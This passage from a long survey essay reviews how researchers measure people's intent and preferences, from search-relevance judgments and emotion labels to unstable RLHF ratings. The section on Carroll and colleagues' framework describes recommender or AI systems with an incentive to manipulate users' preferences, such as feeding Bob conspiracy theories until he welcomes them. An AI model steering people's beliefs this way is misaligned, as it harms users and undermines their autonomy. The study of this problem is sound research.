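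| 5 | Google's top ten | Top ten for the query without its third word | 43 | 24 |

Owners scored higher in all five experiments, and significantly higher in experiments 1, 2 and 5. The differences were small, at most 0.049 on a scale from −1 to +1, but they matter because the number of assessors needed falls with the square of the average score. In experiment 2, owners' preference for the better set was about 30% stronger relative to its spread, which cut the number of assessors needed by 41%.

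Some of the owners' advantage may come from memory. In experiments 2, 3 and 5, the better set was Google's own top ten, which an owner had probably seen before and might have chosen because it looked familiar. Chouldechova and Mease designed experiment 1 to prevent this by making both sets differ from Google's page in every position except the first. Owners still did significantly better in that experiment, so memory can't be the whole explanation, but the saving was only 21%.

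The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering making to its search algorithm. Earlier assessors had judged the change fairly negatively, but measurements of ordinary users' behaviour were much more neutral. Non-owners were again negative, and owners were close to neutral. This is the only one of the six experiments with a check against live users, and the owners' judgments were closer to the live results. But Chouldechova and Mease could not reveal the change or the traffic data, and they admit that readers have no reason to find the argument convincing.

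"Better on average" is also a looser standard than a person's own intent. Someone who prefers the spoiled page for a particular query may be right about what they wanted and still score −1.

### How a ranking can survive wrong labels

Much of the evidence for outside judges comes from TREC, a series of workshops in which research groups test their search systems on the same documents and topics. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) asked whether the systems would finish in a different order if different people judged which documents were relevant. According to slides from NIST, the US standards institute that organises TREC, one main assessor and two others independently judged each topic in one set. Chouldechova and Mease describe the comparison as one between people who had written the topics and people who had not.

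The judges often disagreed. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, give the overlap in Voorhees's study as 0.36, where 1 would mean that the judges had picked exactly the same relevant documents. The order of the systems hardly changed, however. Voorhees compared the orders using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

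where $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.938 according to NIST, so changing judges reversed about 3 pairs in every 100. Parry and colleagues list a slightly lower figure, 0.890, or between 5 and 6 pairs in 100.

A little arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose system A satisfies the searcher on 60% of queries and system B on 50%. A judge gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time, whichever system produced the result. If $s$ is a system's true success rate and $e$ is the judge's error rate, the measured success rate is

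$$s(1-e) + (1-s)e = e + (1-2e)\,s$$

which gives 54% for A and 50% for B. Nearly a third of the verdicts are wrong, but A still comes first. The cost is that the lead has shrunk from 10 points to 4, so the researcher needs about six times as many queries to detect it. Chouldechova and Mease found a milder version of the same cost when they used non-owners.

Outside judges' labels can reliably rank two systems only if the labelling errors affect both systems equally. Suppose that 30 of 100 searchers want something recent without saying so. System A, which favours recent pages, satisfies 24 of them and 35 of the other 70, for a total of 59. System B satisfies 6 and 42, for a total of 48. Judges who assume that all 100 searchers want a general page would credit A with 6 of the 30 and B with 24. The totals would then be 41 for A and 66 for B, which reverses the ranking.

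Voorhees's judges had some protection against such shared mistakes. Verberne and colleagues' judges had only the queries, while Voorhees's had topics with descriptions averaging 20 words and further explanations averaging 65, by Parry and colleagues' count. An outsider could learn a good deal from these about what counted as relevant.

Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment on a 2019 collection that has no such descriptions. Eight academics who study search rejudged the documents, two per query. Their judgments had an overlap of only 0.15 with one another and with the originals, although the four-grade relevance scale may explain some of the drop. The old and new judgments still ranked the systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.897. But some systems fell substantially, especially those that used commercial language models or had learned from them. The best systems had been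 scoring 0.78 to 0.80 on the standard measure, close to the roughly 0.81 that Parry and colleagues consider a reasonable ceiling given how much people disagree. A stable ranking is therefore less useful for choosing between two leading systems than for separating good systems from bad.

None of the judges in that study had typed the queries, so it shows that one group of outsiders can replace another. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared judgments by the people who had created the topics, by experts who had not created them, and by people who were neither creators nor experts. The three groups agreed little about individual documents, and replacing one group with another caused small but consistent changes in how the systems ranked. Bailey and colleagues concluded that judges with no connection to the task might not be adequate substitutes, and that the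 topics' creators were preferable.

Outside judges struggle to evaluate systems that infer intent. If two people type the same query and a system correctly gives them different answers because it knows their histories, a judge who sees only the query cannot tell that both answers are right. The better the system recognises individuals, the more of its successes such a judge will miss. Chouldechova and Mease expected personalised results to widen the gap between query owners' and non-owners' judgments, perhaps so far that non-owners' judgments would become useless for many experiments.

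### Searchers who misdescribe their own queries

Users' own labels can also be wrong. Lewandowski and colleagues took 49,919 queries from T-Online, a German web portal, and had two crowd workers label each one. They then used a link on the results page to invite people who typed any of the same queries to fill in a short questionnaire, and 549 did. The searchers' answers matched the crowd's labels exactly for only 11% of queries.

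In the table, the crowd's lower figure counts queries where both workers chose the type, and the higher figure adds those where only one did. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the share of matches expected if searchers and workers had answered at random in those proportions.

| Type of intent | Searchers | Crowd | Matches | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 35% | 68–80% | 45% | 41–44% |
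| Transactional | 78% | 31–65% | 62% | 39–58% |
| Commercial | 31% | 25–45% | 60% | 52–60% |
| Local | 7% | 4–9% | 85% | 85–90% |

The 85% agreement on local queries is no better than chance if a shared "no" counts as a match, as it presumably does, because both groups said no to nearly every query. Lewandowski and colleagues nevertheless single out local queries for their high agreement.

The researchers attributed only part of the disagreement to the crowd. For 76% of the queries, they found at least one sign that the searcher had answered implausibly. Some people had typed an address such as facebook.com and then said they had no specific website in mind. Others described their searching in general instead of the query they had just typed. Click data also gave some support to the crowd's labels. Both workers had chosen "navigational" for 81% of the queries where at least 90% of clicks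 went to the first result, a click pattern one would expect when people are looking for a known site.

After the researchers discarded the most doubtful answers, 260 remained, and the two groups' shares of navigational queries were much closer, at 56% and 63%. That improvement is partly circular, because the researchers discarded some answers for contradicting what an outsider would infer from the query. A person who types "Yahoo" and says they aren't looking for a particular site may have misread the question, or may want news about the company.

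To answer the questionnaire, people had to know what they wanted and translate it into the researchers' categories. Someone can easily know what they want and still choose the wrong category. Visitors to a web portal had little reason to study the options, whereas Verberne and colleagues' academics practised on three example queries first, and Chouldechova and Mease's query owners only had to say which page they preferred. Lewandowski and colleagues also suggest that some searchers didn't yet know what they were looking for, in which case a clearer form would not have helped.

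### Emotion labels by authors, strangers and language models

Language models now do much of the labelling that crowd workers used to do. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared emotion labels from models and from other people with the writers' own. Labelling intent poses the same problem, since a stranger has to infer from a short text something that only its writer experienced.

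The participants, 123 social media users in the United States, submitted their own posts from the past year and marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each one expressed. Six strangers labelled each of the 729 posts. Three shared the age group, gender and race of the post's author, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts. In the table, precision is the share of the emotions the judges chose that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's emotions that the judges found. All figures are averages across emotions.

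| Judges | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Kappa between the authors' own labels and the majority label from either people or models ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models did better than people overall, but only in recall. They tended to select more emotions for each post, which finds more of the right ones but doesn't make each selection more likely to be correct. Newer models may do better, though some of the missing information isn't in the text. For example, one author wrote a post introducing a pet dove called Toki, with a smiley face, and had felt love, excitement and optimism. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made little practical difference.

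The models also agreed with one another more than the human judges did. For a typical emotion, all five models gave the same verdict on 84% of posts, compared with 70% for the human judges. Much of this is agreement that an emotion is absent, since most posts express only a few of the 27. But a researcher who took the models' consensus as a sign of quality would have trusted these labels more than their match with the authors' own labels justifies.

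Mixing up similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, explains only part of the mismatch. When Li and colleagues merged the labels into seven broad groups, F1 rose to 0.54 for the models and to 0.47 for people similar to the author, but many errors remained.

The labels people gave their own posts are also open to question. Two of the researchers looked for labels with no reasonable basis in the post, and the team flagged about 9% of all labels. Li and colleagues kept these in the analysis because no outsider can verify what someone felt. Some people were also labelling posts they had written months earlier, so they may have been inferring the emotion from the text, much as a stranger would.

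### Intentions that phone users typed themselves

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a program can work out what people are doing on their phones. The test contains 72,511 intentions, such as ordering a latte without ice through a delivery app, each paired with the taps and swipes that carried it out. The intention labels come from two very different sources.

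Phone users wrote 13,149 of the intent labels. A smartphone manufacturer recruited 90 people, and its software recorded what they did on their phones in March and April 2024. Each time a participant switched apps, a pop-up asked them to describe briefly why they were using the current app. The manufacturer then removed private details and rewrote each answer as a concise task description, so the final wording is not entirely the participant's.

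Language models wrote the other 59,362. They invented intentions to suit user profiles, some of which summarised the real participants' behaviour and some of which were fictional, and a separate program carried out the intentions on simulated phones. Ten students rated samples of real and invented intentions for realism without knowing which was which. Real intentions averaged 4.19 out of 5, and those invented for fictional profiles averaged 3.55. Outsiders therefore found the invented intentions fairly plausible, even though no user had held them.

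Yan and colleagues used the invented intentions only for training and took all their test data from the real participants. Their scores therefore compare a model's description of an intention with one from the person who had it, which is rare for a dataset of this size. To measure similarity, they convert both descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculate the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 for a perfect match.

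Models without special training scored between 0.11 and 0.32, and the best after training scored 0.50. The models first had to divide a stream of actions into separate intentions, and the untrained ones mostly put the boundaries in the wrong places, which put them at a further disadvantage. Trained models placed 97% to 100% of the boundaries correctly, but they could have learned to do this by starting a new intention at every switch of app, as the recording software had. Most people would say that someone comparing prices in two shopping apps has one intention, but in this dataset they have two.

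When the boundaries were right, most of the remaining errors were descriptions that were too general or left out details. For example, if a user orders a coffee with no ice and the program reports "order a coffee", it gets most of the request right but would still deliver the wrong drink.

These labels have an advantage over the others because participants stated their intention in the pop-up while they were using the app, not two days or several months later. But if someone opens a shopping app to check on a delivery and ends up buying a mug, the label covers only the delivery.

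Yan and colleagues also had an agent predict a user's next intention and carry it out on a simulated phone. The best version completed 22.7% of tasks using its own prediction and 47.6% when given the user's stated intention instead, so wrong guesses about intent accounted for a large part of the failures. They have not yet tested whether phone users would find the agent's suggestions useful or welcome.

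## Evidence that people's preferences shift or are formed when asked

Scoring an inference against the user's own label assumes that the user had a definite intent before being asked. Psychologists and survey researchers have tested that assumption since the 1960s, mostly by asking people for the same judgement twice or in two ways.

### Prices, choices and survey answers

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male undergraduates choose between pairs of bets and later price each bet separately. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest amount, and the other offered a larger prize at longer odds. Someone who prefers the safer bet should also price it higher, but many of the students chose the safer bet and then priced the riskier one higher.

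One student gave both kinds of answer three times, and Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed him about the two bets below. The average result is what each bet would earn per play in the long run.

| | Riskier bet | Safer bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 35/36 to win 400 points |
| Chance of losing | 25/36 to lose 150 points | 1/36 to lose 100 points |
| Average result | 385 points | 386 points |
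| The student's three prices | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |
| Times the student chose it | 0 | 3 |

The student was consistent each time he chose and each time he set a price, so carelessness can't explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, whereas a choice between two bets has no natural starting point. The size of the prize therefore affects prices more than choices. Their Las Vegas follow-up, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among casino patrons, including for bets that lose money on average.

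A reversal doesn't prove that people have no underlying preference. Cason and Plott's experiment with the $2 card showed that people can misreport a value that never changes, so the student may have known which bet he liked but priced the bets badly. Whether or not he had an underlying preference, a program that learned from his prices would rank the bets in the opposite order from one that learned from his choices.

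Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) gave a broader account of such findings. As Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues summarise it in *Position* (2026), people form a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. A well-known example is that people choose differently when a medical treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

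In a 1964 study of political opinion, by Ghafouri and colleagues' account, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same question, months apart, were only weakly related on several issues. He concluded that many people had no opinion and had answered anyway. Later researchers suggested that such people answer because they want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant, and found that answers shift dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Preference-learning studies that force people to pick one of two clips also leave out that option.

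### Four reasons for a changed answer

Suppose the Lisbon traveller chooses Hotel A over Hotel B, and a week later chooses B over A. At least four things could explain the reversal.

| Cause | What happened | What more questions would show | What a program should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The traveller preferred A throughout but once clicked the wrong button | Nearly all repeats favour A | The traveller wants A |
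| No preference | The hotels were equally good, and the form had no button for a tie | Repeats split about evenly, and the traveller picks "no preference" when they can | Either hotel will do |
| A preference formed on the spot | The first page led with prices and the second with photographs | A wins when prices come first, B when photographs do | The traveller cares about both, and the page decides which counts more |
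| A change for good reason | The traveller learned that A is above a nightclub | B wins from then on, and the traveller can explain why | The traveller now wants B, though A matched what they wanted before |

A researcher can't tell these cases apart from two conflicting answers alone. They would have to repeat the question several times, vary how it looks, allow ties and ask for reasons. The second and third cases also overlap, because a traveller who hardly cares is easily swayed by a photograph. Researchers can use this sensitivity deliberately, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did when they reworded questions to fit a preference model.

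Treating all four as noise leads to different mistakes. Averaging many answers removes wrong clicks. But if most booking pages lead with photographs, it only makes the program more confident that the traveller wants B. And if the traveller has just found out about the nightclub, it gives the outdated answers as much weight as the informed one.

### Repeated ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in two collections of human judgements that researchers use to study how language models should behave. The first, PRISM, was introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) and contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants typed an opening message, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a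 score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to participants. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

The second is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which contains 150 requests that someone might make to an AI system. The same 100 people rated how harmful each request was, from 0 to 100. The researchers chose mostly borderline requests on which people were likely to disagree, so the ratings are probably less stable than ratings of ordinary requests would be.

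Some people in PRISM rated the same reply by the same model to the same message more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the two scores differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by likely cause.

| Their category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
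| Mistake in doing the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the question scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These examples show that large swings happen, but not how often, because the researchers analysed only cases with large swings. The categories are also partly a matter of definition. The researchers put a case in the first category mainly when they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about the reply, so it isn't surprising that every greeting is in it. Participants may also have been judging each reply against the others on the screen. The researchers matched the message, the reply and the model, but not those other replies, and a plain greeting could deserve a lower score beside a warmer reply than beside a broken one.

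Their estimate of how common inconsistency is in PRISM is hard to interpret. They compared scores that the same person gave to very similar messages and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. The main results include 683 pairs of similar messages, 20% of them inconsistent, but a check in the appendix with the same similarity threshold includes 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. Over 26,000 of the appendix pairs have identical messages. Since PRISM has 8,011 conversations, many of these pairs probably compare different replies to the same message, which people could reasonably score differently.

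PluriHarms provides a better test of wording. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged to be equivalent.

| Pair | Average ratings | Within 15 points | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89.0% | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63.3% | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58.2% | 24.2% |

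Nearly everyone rated the two wordings in the harmless pair consistently. On the app pair, many people changed their ratings a lot, but in both directions, so the averages hardly changed. On the reactor pair, people rated one wording 15 points higher on average, and one person rated the two at 100 and 0. People may have formed this preference in response to alarming words, or they may have made a reasonable distinction, because the lower-rated request mentioned maximising power output, which some may have taken for an engineering goal. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

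#### Removing the less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio. Language models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and for rater $a$ and theme $t$ the ratio is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}$$

The ratio divides the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random selection of the same size from all that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores vary as much within a theme as in a random selection, which the researchers read as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

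According to the paper's abstract, removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. The appendix supports smaller effects. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and used a score of 50 as the cutoff between harmful and harmless. The majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the published figure.

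The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, and the more consistent half rated requests as more harmful. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would change if they removed a random half, so some of the 17 changes may be due to chance.

A more serious problem with the ratio is that it never compares two answers to the same question. Suppose two people each rate ten requests, five about privacy and five about self-harm, and the requests in each theme range from harmless to dreadful. The first person rates the requests in each theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity. The second gives 10 to everything about privacy and 90 to everything about self-harm. The first person's ratio is about 1.1 and the second's is 0, so by this measure the more discerning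 rater is the one without real preferences. PluriHarms deliberately includes requests of varying severity, so this could easily affect the results. The gap between the halves may therefore partly reflect a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge each request on its details.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce better reward models. They recommend repeating 5–8% of questions for each rater, which would measure stability directly and add about 5% to the cost of a dataset. This recommendation doesn't depend on the ratio.

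### Secretly swapped answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their recorded preference. The method comes from experiments on "choice blindness", in which psychologists asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

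Fifty online participants each read a series of short conversations, compared two AI replies and selected the better one. On the next page, they saw the reply they had selected and were asked to justify their choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected reply instead, under a heading that called it their choice. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, the person praised it for "specific and accurate information".

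Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants detected none. But nine of those 39 described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, and some justifications matched the original choice instead of the displayed reply. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness. Some may have noticed and said nothing, perhaps because they assumed a technical fault or didn't want to argue with the experimenter.

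The experiment shows that people's explanations are poor evidence of why they chose something, but it is weaker evidence that their choices are arbitrary. Participants saw only one reply on the justification page, without its original label, so they had to remember a text they had just read for the first time. Someone could have good reasons for a choice, forget which reply they had chosen, and defend the wrong one. Wu would have had to ask people to choose again to find out whether their choices were stable. The original click was also still the person's real answer, so failing to notice a swap doesn't mean that an ordinary dataset contains a wrong label.

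In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in an existing dataset to test how unstable answers would affect a reward model. For the smaller of two models, reversing about 16% of labels halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected replies. For the larger model, it took about 33%. The usual measure, how often the model picks the preferred reply, showed little of the damage at first, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. If people's answers are least stable on close calls, as one would expect, the labels most likely to be reversed are also the ones whose reversal does the most harm.

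### How instability limits a score

If people don't always repeat their own answers, no method of inferring intent can be expected to match those answers every time. Suppose a traveller has a stable leaning towards one of two hotels, and each answer independently matches that leaning with probability $p$. The traveller gives the same answer twice if both answers match the leaning or both miss it. If this happens 80% of the time, then

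$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.8, \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.8)-1}}{2} \approx 0.89$$

A program that knew the traveller's leaning perfectly would match a single answer 89% of the time. The other 11% would be the traveller's own errors, but a researcher who saw that score might spend months trying to eliminate them.

The calculation assumes that the traveller is equally steady about every question. Suppose instead that the traveller has a firm view on 60% of questions and no leaning on the rest. They would repeat every firm answer and half of the others, so they would still repeat 80% of their answers overall. But the best possible program would now match only 80% of answers, and its results on the 40% of questions where the traveller has no leaning would be luck. For any other mixture of strong and weak leanings, the highest possible match rate is between 80% and 89%.

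*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides real repeat rates. Participants compared two replies to messages from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten people returned after three days and redid 75 of the comparisons. The last two columns show the results of the two calculations above.

| First answer | Same side after three days | Limit if all leanings are equally strong | Limit if leanings are either firm or absent |
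|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 73.9% | 85% | 74% |
| "Slightly better" | 58.6% | 71% | 59% |
| All | 68.0% | 80% | 68% |

The best model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the "much better" answers, which may be close to the best possible, given a limit of 74% to 85%. The limits are rough because they rest on only 46 repeated "much better" answers, and because people could also answer "about the same", which lowers the repeat rate.

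In a larger study, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years. Each participant talked to four models at once, then both rated and ranked the conversations. Their ratings and rankings gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time, although they made both in the same session. When GPT-4o read the conversations and guessed each person's ranking, it got the favourite right 40.1% of the time. Choosing at random would give 25%, so GPT-4o got about a third of the way from chance to the 68.8% agreement between people's own ratings and rankings.

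The participants' favourites depended on the method in other ways too. In 72.3% of cases, ratings agreed with how much people said they would pay. Measures of behaviour, such as which model a person spoke to first or wrote to most, agreed with stated preferences only about 30–39% of the time. A program that learned from such behaviour would therefore often pick a different favourite from one that learned from ratings, much as prices and choices gave different rankings of the student's bets.

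General wishes may be steadier than judgements about particular replies. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the description of good AI behaviour that each had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited the description when given the chance, though usually only a little. However, Wu's results suggest that people readily endorse whatever they are shown as their own view, so a stricter test would have asked participants to write a new description before seeing the old one.

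#### When there is no stable leaning

The formula fails if a person forms a preference on the spot. For example, the traveller who always chooses A when prices come first and B when photographs do will choose A both times if the researcher asks twice with prices first. The formula then gives $p = 1$, which suggests a perfectly stable preference for A. A program that learned this preference would be wrong on every page that showed photographs first.

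If the researcher shuffles the two layouts at random, the traveller repeats their answer half the time. The formula gives $p = 0.5$, which suggests there is nothing to learn, but a program given the layout would predict every answer correctly. Predicting this behaviour would still not establish which hotel to book for someone who isn't looking at either page.

Answers may also not be independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes the limit look too high. Others may change their answer because they learned something between the two sessions, which lowers the repeat rate. A program given that information could exceed the calculated limit.

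#### What a weak leaning is worth

Human judgements can be useful despite some instability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many are probably stable, particularly when one reply is clearly better than the other. They also accept that someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that researchers can measure and may reasonably use for training.

If someone chooses one option 75% of the time and their answers are independent, two answers will match only 62.5% of the time, but the majority of five will favor that option about 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this leaning directly, as a difference in reward of about 1.1. With many comparisons of related options, a program can learn this difference without asking anyone the same question five times.

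The researcher still needs to know why the other 25% of answers differ. If the traveller sometimes misreads the page, the program should book A. If the traveller prefers A only when the page leads with prices, as three-quarters of the pages do, the 75% depends on the website as much as on the traveller, and a redesign could reverse the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers with a richer model of noise still need to distinguish these cases, because they would collect more answers in the first case and change the question in the second.

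### Preferences that change during the interaction

Some preferences change because of the system that is trying to learn them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematics to cover this. In the standard model, a person has one reward function throughout. In theirs, the person has a mental state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which may be different at every step. The system's action $a_t$ affects both the world and the person:

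$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each mental state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best under the reward function of every mental state the person could reach.

Their main example is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he dislikes the theories, and being shown one is worth −100 to him. Seeing one turns him into a believer, for whom each further one is worth 100. Suppose the system shows him three in a row, and count leaving him alone as 0. Scoring each one by Bob's judgement at the time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which favours showing them. Scoring all three by his original judgement gives −300, and by his final judgement 300.

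The equations don't determine which total is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. If Bob had hated his first three piano lessons and then come to love playing, many people would side with his final judgement.

They compare eight possible goals for a system, each of which gives authority to different preferences.

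| Goal | Preferences that count | Similar existing methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those at the start | Learning a reward model once, then training on it | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| Real-time reward | Those at each moment | Recommender systems that learn from clicks | Can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those at the end, applied to everything before | RLHF, because people judge finished answers | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
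| Myopic reward | Those at the moment, with no thought for later steps | Short-sighted recommender systems; some forms of RLHF | Can still influence people, for example with clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Some earlier research on recommender systems | Gives up on helping the person to improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | A new proposal | Often permits only doing nothing |
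| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Correcting for cognitive biases | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each of which must find the system no worse than inaction | A new proposal | Often permits only doing nothing |

Testing involves the same choice between earlier, present and later preferences, even when nobody mentions it. VagueBench scores assistants against the request as the user first wrote it, which is an earlier preference. The phone users who answered a pop-up while using an app stated a present preference. The academics in Verberne and colleagues' study gave a later one, because they labelled their searches up to two days afterwards. People who rate a plan after acting on it also give a later preference. If a traveller asks for a quiet hotel and an assistant talks them into a lively one that they end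 up loving, the assistant fails when scored against the earlier preference but succeeds when scored against the later one.

The traveller knows more when making later judgements, but the assistant has also had time to influence them. Carroll and colleagues prove that this problem arises in a simplified setting for systems that maximise real-time reward. A person has two possible mental states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the second allows a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring it about, whether or not the person wanted to change. Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others, such as an incentive to show clickbait, which brings immediate reward but loses the user's trust later.

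#### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose rules for how they may do so. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A system would try to improve the person's well-being over the whole interaction, subject to five constraints:

- inner coherence, which limits conflict between the layers;
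- reflective endorsement, which requires that the person not reject what happened when they look back on it;
- bounded influence, which limits how far and how fast the system may shift preferences;
- epistemic integrity, which forbids making the person's factual errors worse;
- empowerment under uncertainty, which favours keeping options open when the system is unsure what the person wants.

Reflective endorsement is the closest of the five to a ground truth. Kanwal and Tran measure it by how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, according to the person's preferences at the final step, $\theta_T$. They call the standard reflective, but in their equations it is a later preference. Bob passes the test easily because by the end he is glad to have seen the conspiracy theories. The constraints on influence and on factual error would have to protect him, and the constraint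 on factual error would do so only if the system or someone supervising it could tell that the theories were false.

A fuller reflective standard would use the judgement a person reaches after learning the relevant facts and having time to think. In Carroll and colleagues' scheme, this would be a privileged reward, and someone would have to decide which facts are relevant and how much thinking is enough. The traveller, for example, might compare both hotels' prices, photographs and noise complaints before answering, then answer again the next day. This would remove some effects of how the options were presented, but it might also create a preference the traveller didn't have when they made the request.

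The proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure each quantity and where to set the limits. Bounded influence may be the easiest to test. It compares the average preferences people develop with a system to those they would develop under some baseline, such as planning a trip alone. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one traveller, but a researcher could randomly assign travellers to plan with or without an assistant and compare what the two groups want. Both groups would need to answer an identically worded questionnaire, and even then the measured shift could depend on whether people had to choose hotels or price them.

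## Studies of people pursuing their own goals

When people bring their own goals to a study, the researcher has to learn the true intent from them, because no card or profile specifies it. Participants can label what they were doing, make further decisions for a program to predict, or report later whether they are happy with the result. Researchers can also study what people do with products they already use.

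### Five days of self-labelled browsing

He and Yilmaz (2017), in *User Behaviour and Task Characteristics*, recorded 23 people's web browsing for five days. A browser extension logged searches, clicks and switches between tabs while participants used their own laptops as usual. At the end of each day, participants deleted anything they didn't want to share, listed the tasks they had been working on, and matched each remaining search and page visit to a task. The ground truth is therefore the participants' own labels, usually given within hours of the activity.

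Participants named 289 tasks. They never typed a query in 41% of them, so a study of query logs would have missed those tasks. They left and resumed 86% of tasks, and the median task took eight stretches of activity.

He and Yilmaz used these labels to check a common way of inferring tasks from logs, which assumes that a person has moved on if enough time passes between two queries. With a five-minute cutoff, the rule did moderately well at detecting whether consecutive queries belonged to different tasks (F1 = 0.59). But people mostly switched tasks without typing a query. When the researchers counted those switches too, the rule found fewer than 2% of them.

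A label such as "Flight home" shows which clicks belong together, but not whether price or arrival time mattered more. Participants described 135 of their tasks in more detail, including ten about travel. Their ratings of the thinking these ten tasks required covered every level from remembering a fact to creating something new, so even the travel tasks had very different aims.

The instructions may also have influenced the labels. He and Yilmaz gave "planning a vacation" and "write a report" as examples of tasks, and writing and travel were the most common topics after shopping among the tasks participants described. These topics may instead be common because students often write and travel. All 23 participants were under 35 and had answered flyers on a university campus. The extension didn't record searches on phones or tablets, where five participants did about half their searching.

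Participants took 15 to 30 minutes to label one day's log. For 23 people over five days, that is about 29 to 58 hours in total, which helps explain why such studies are small.

### Predicting a person's next decisions

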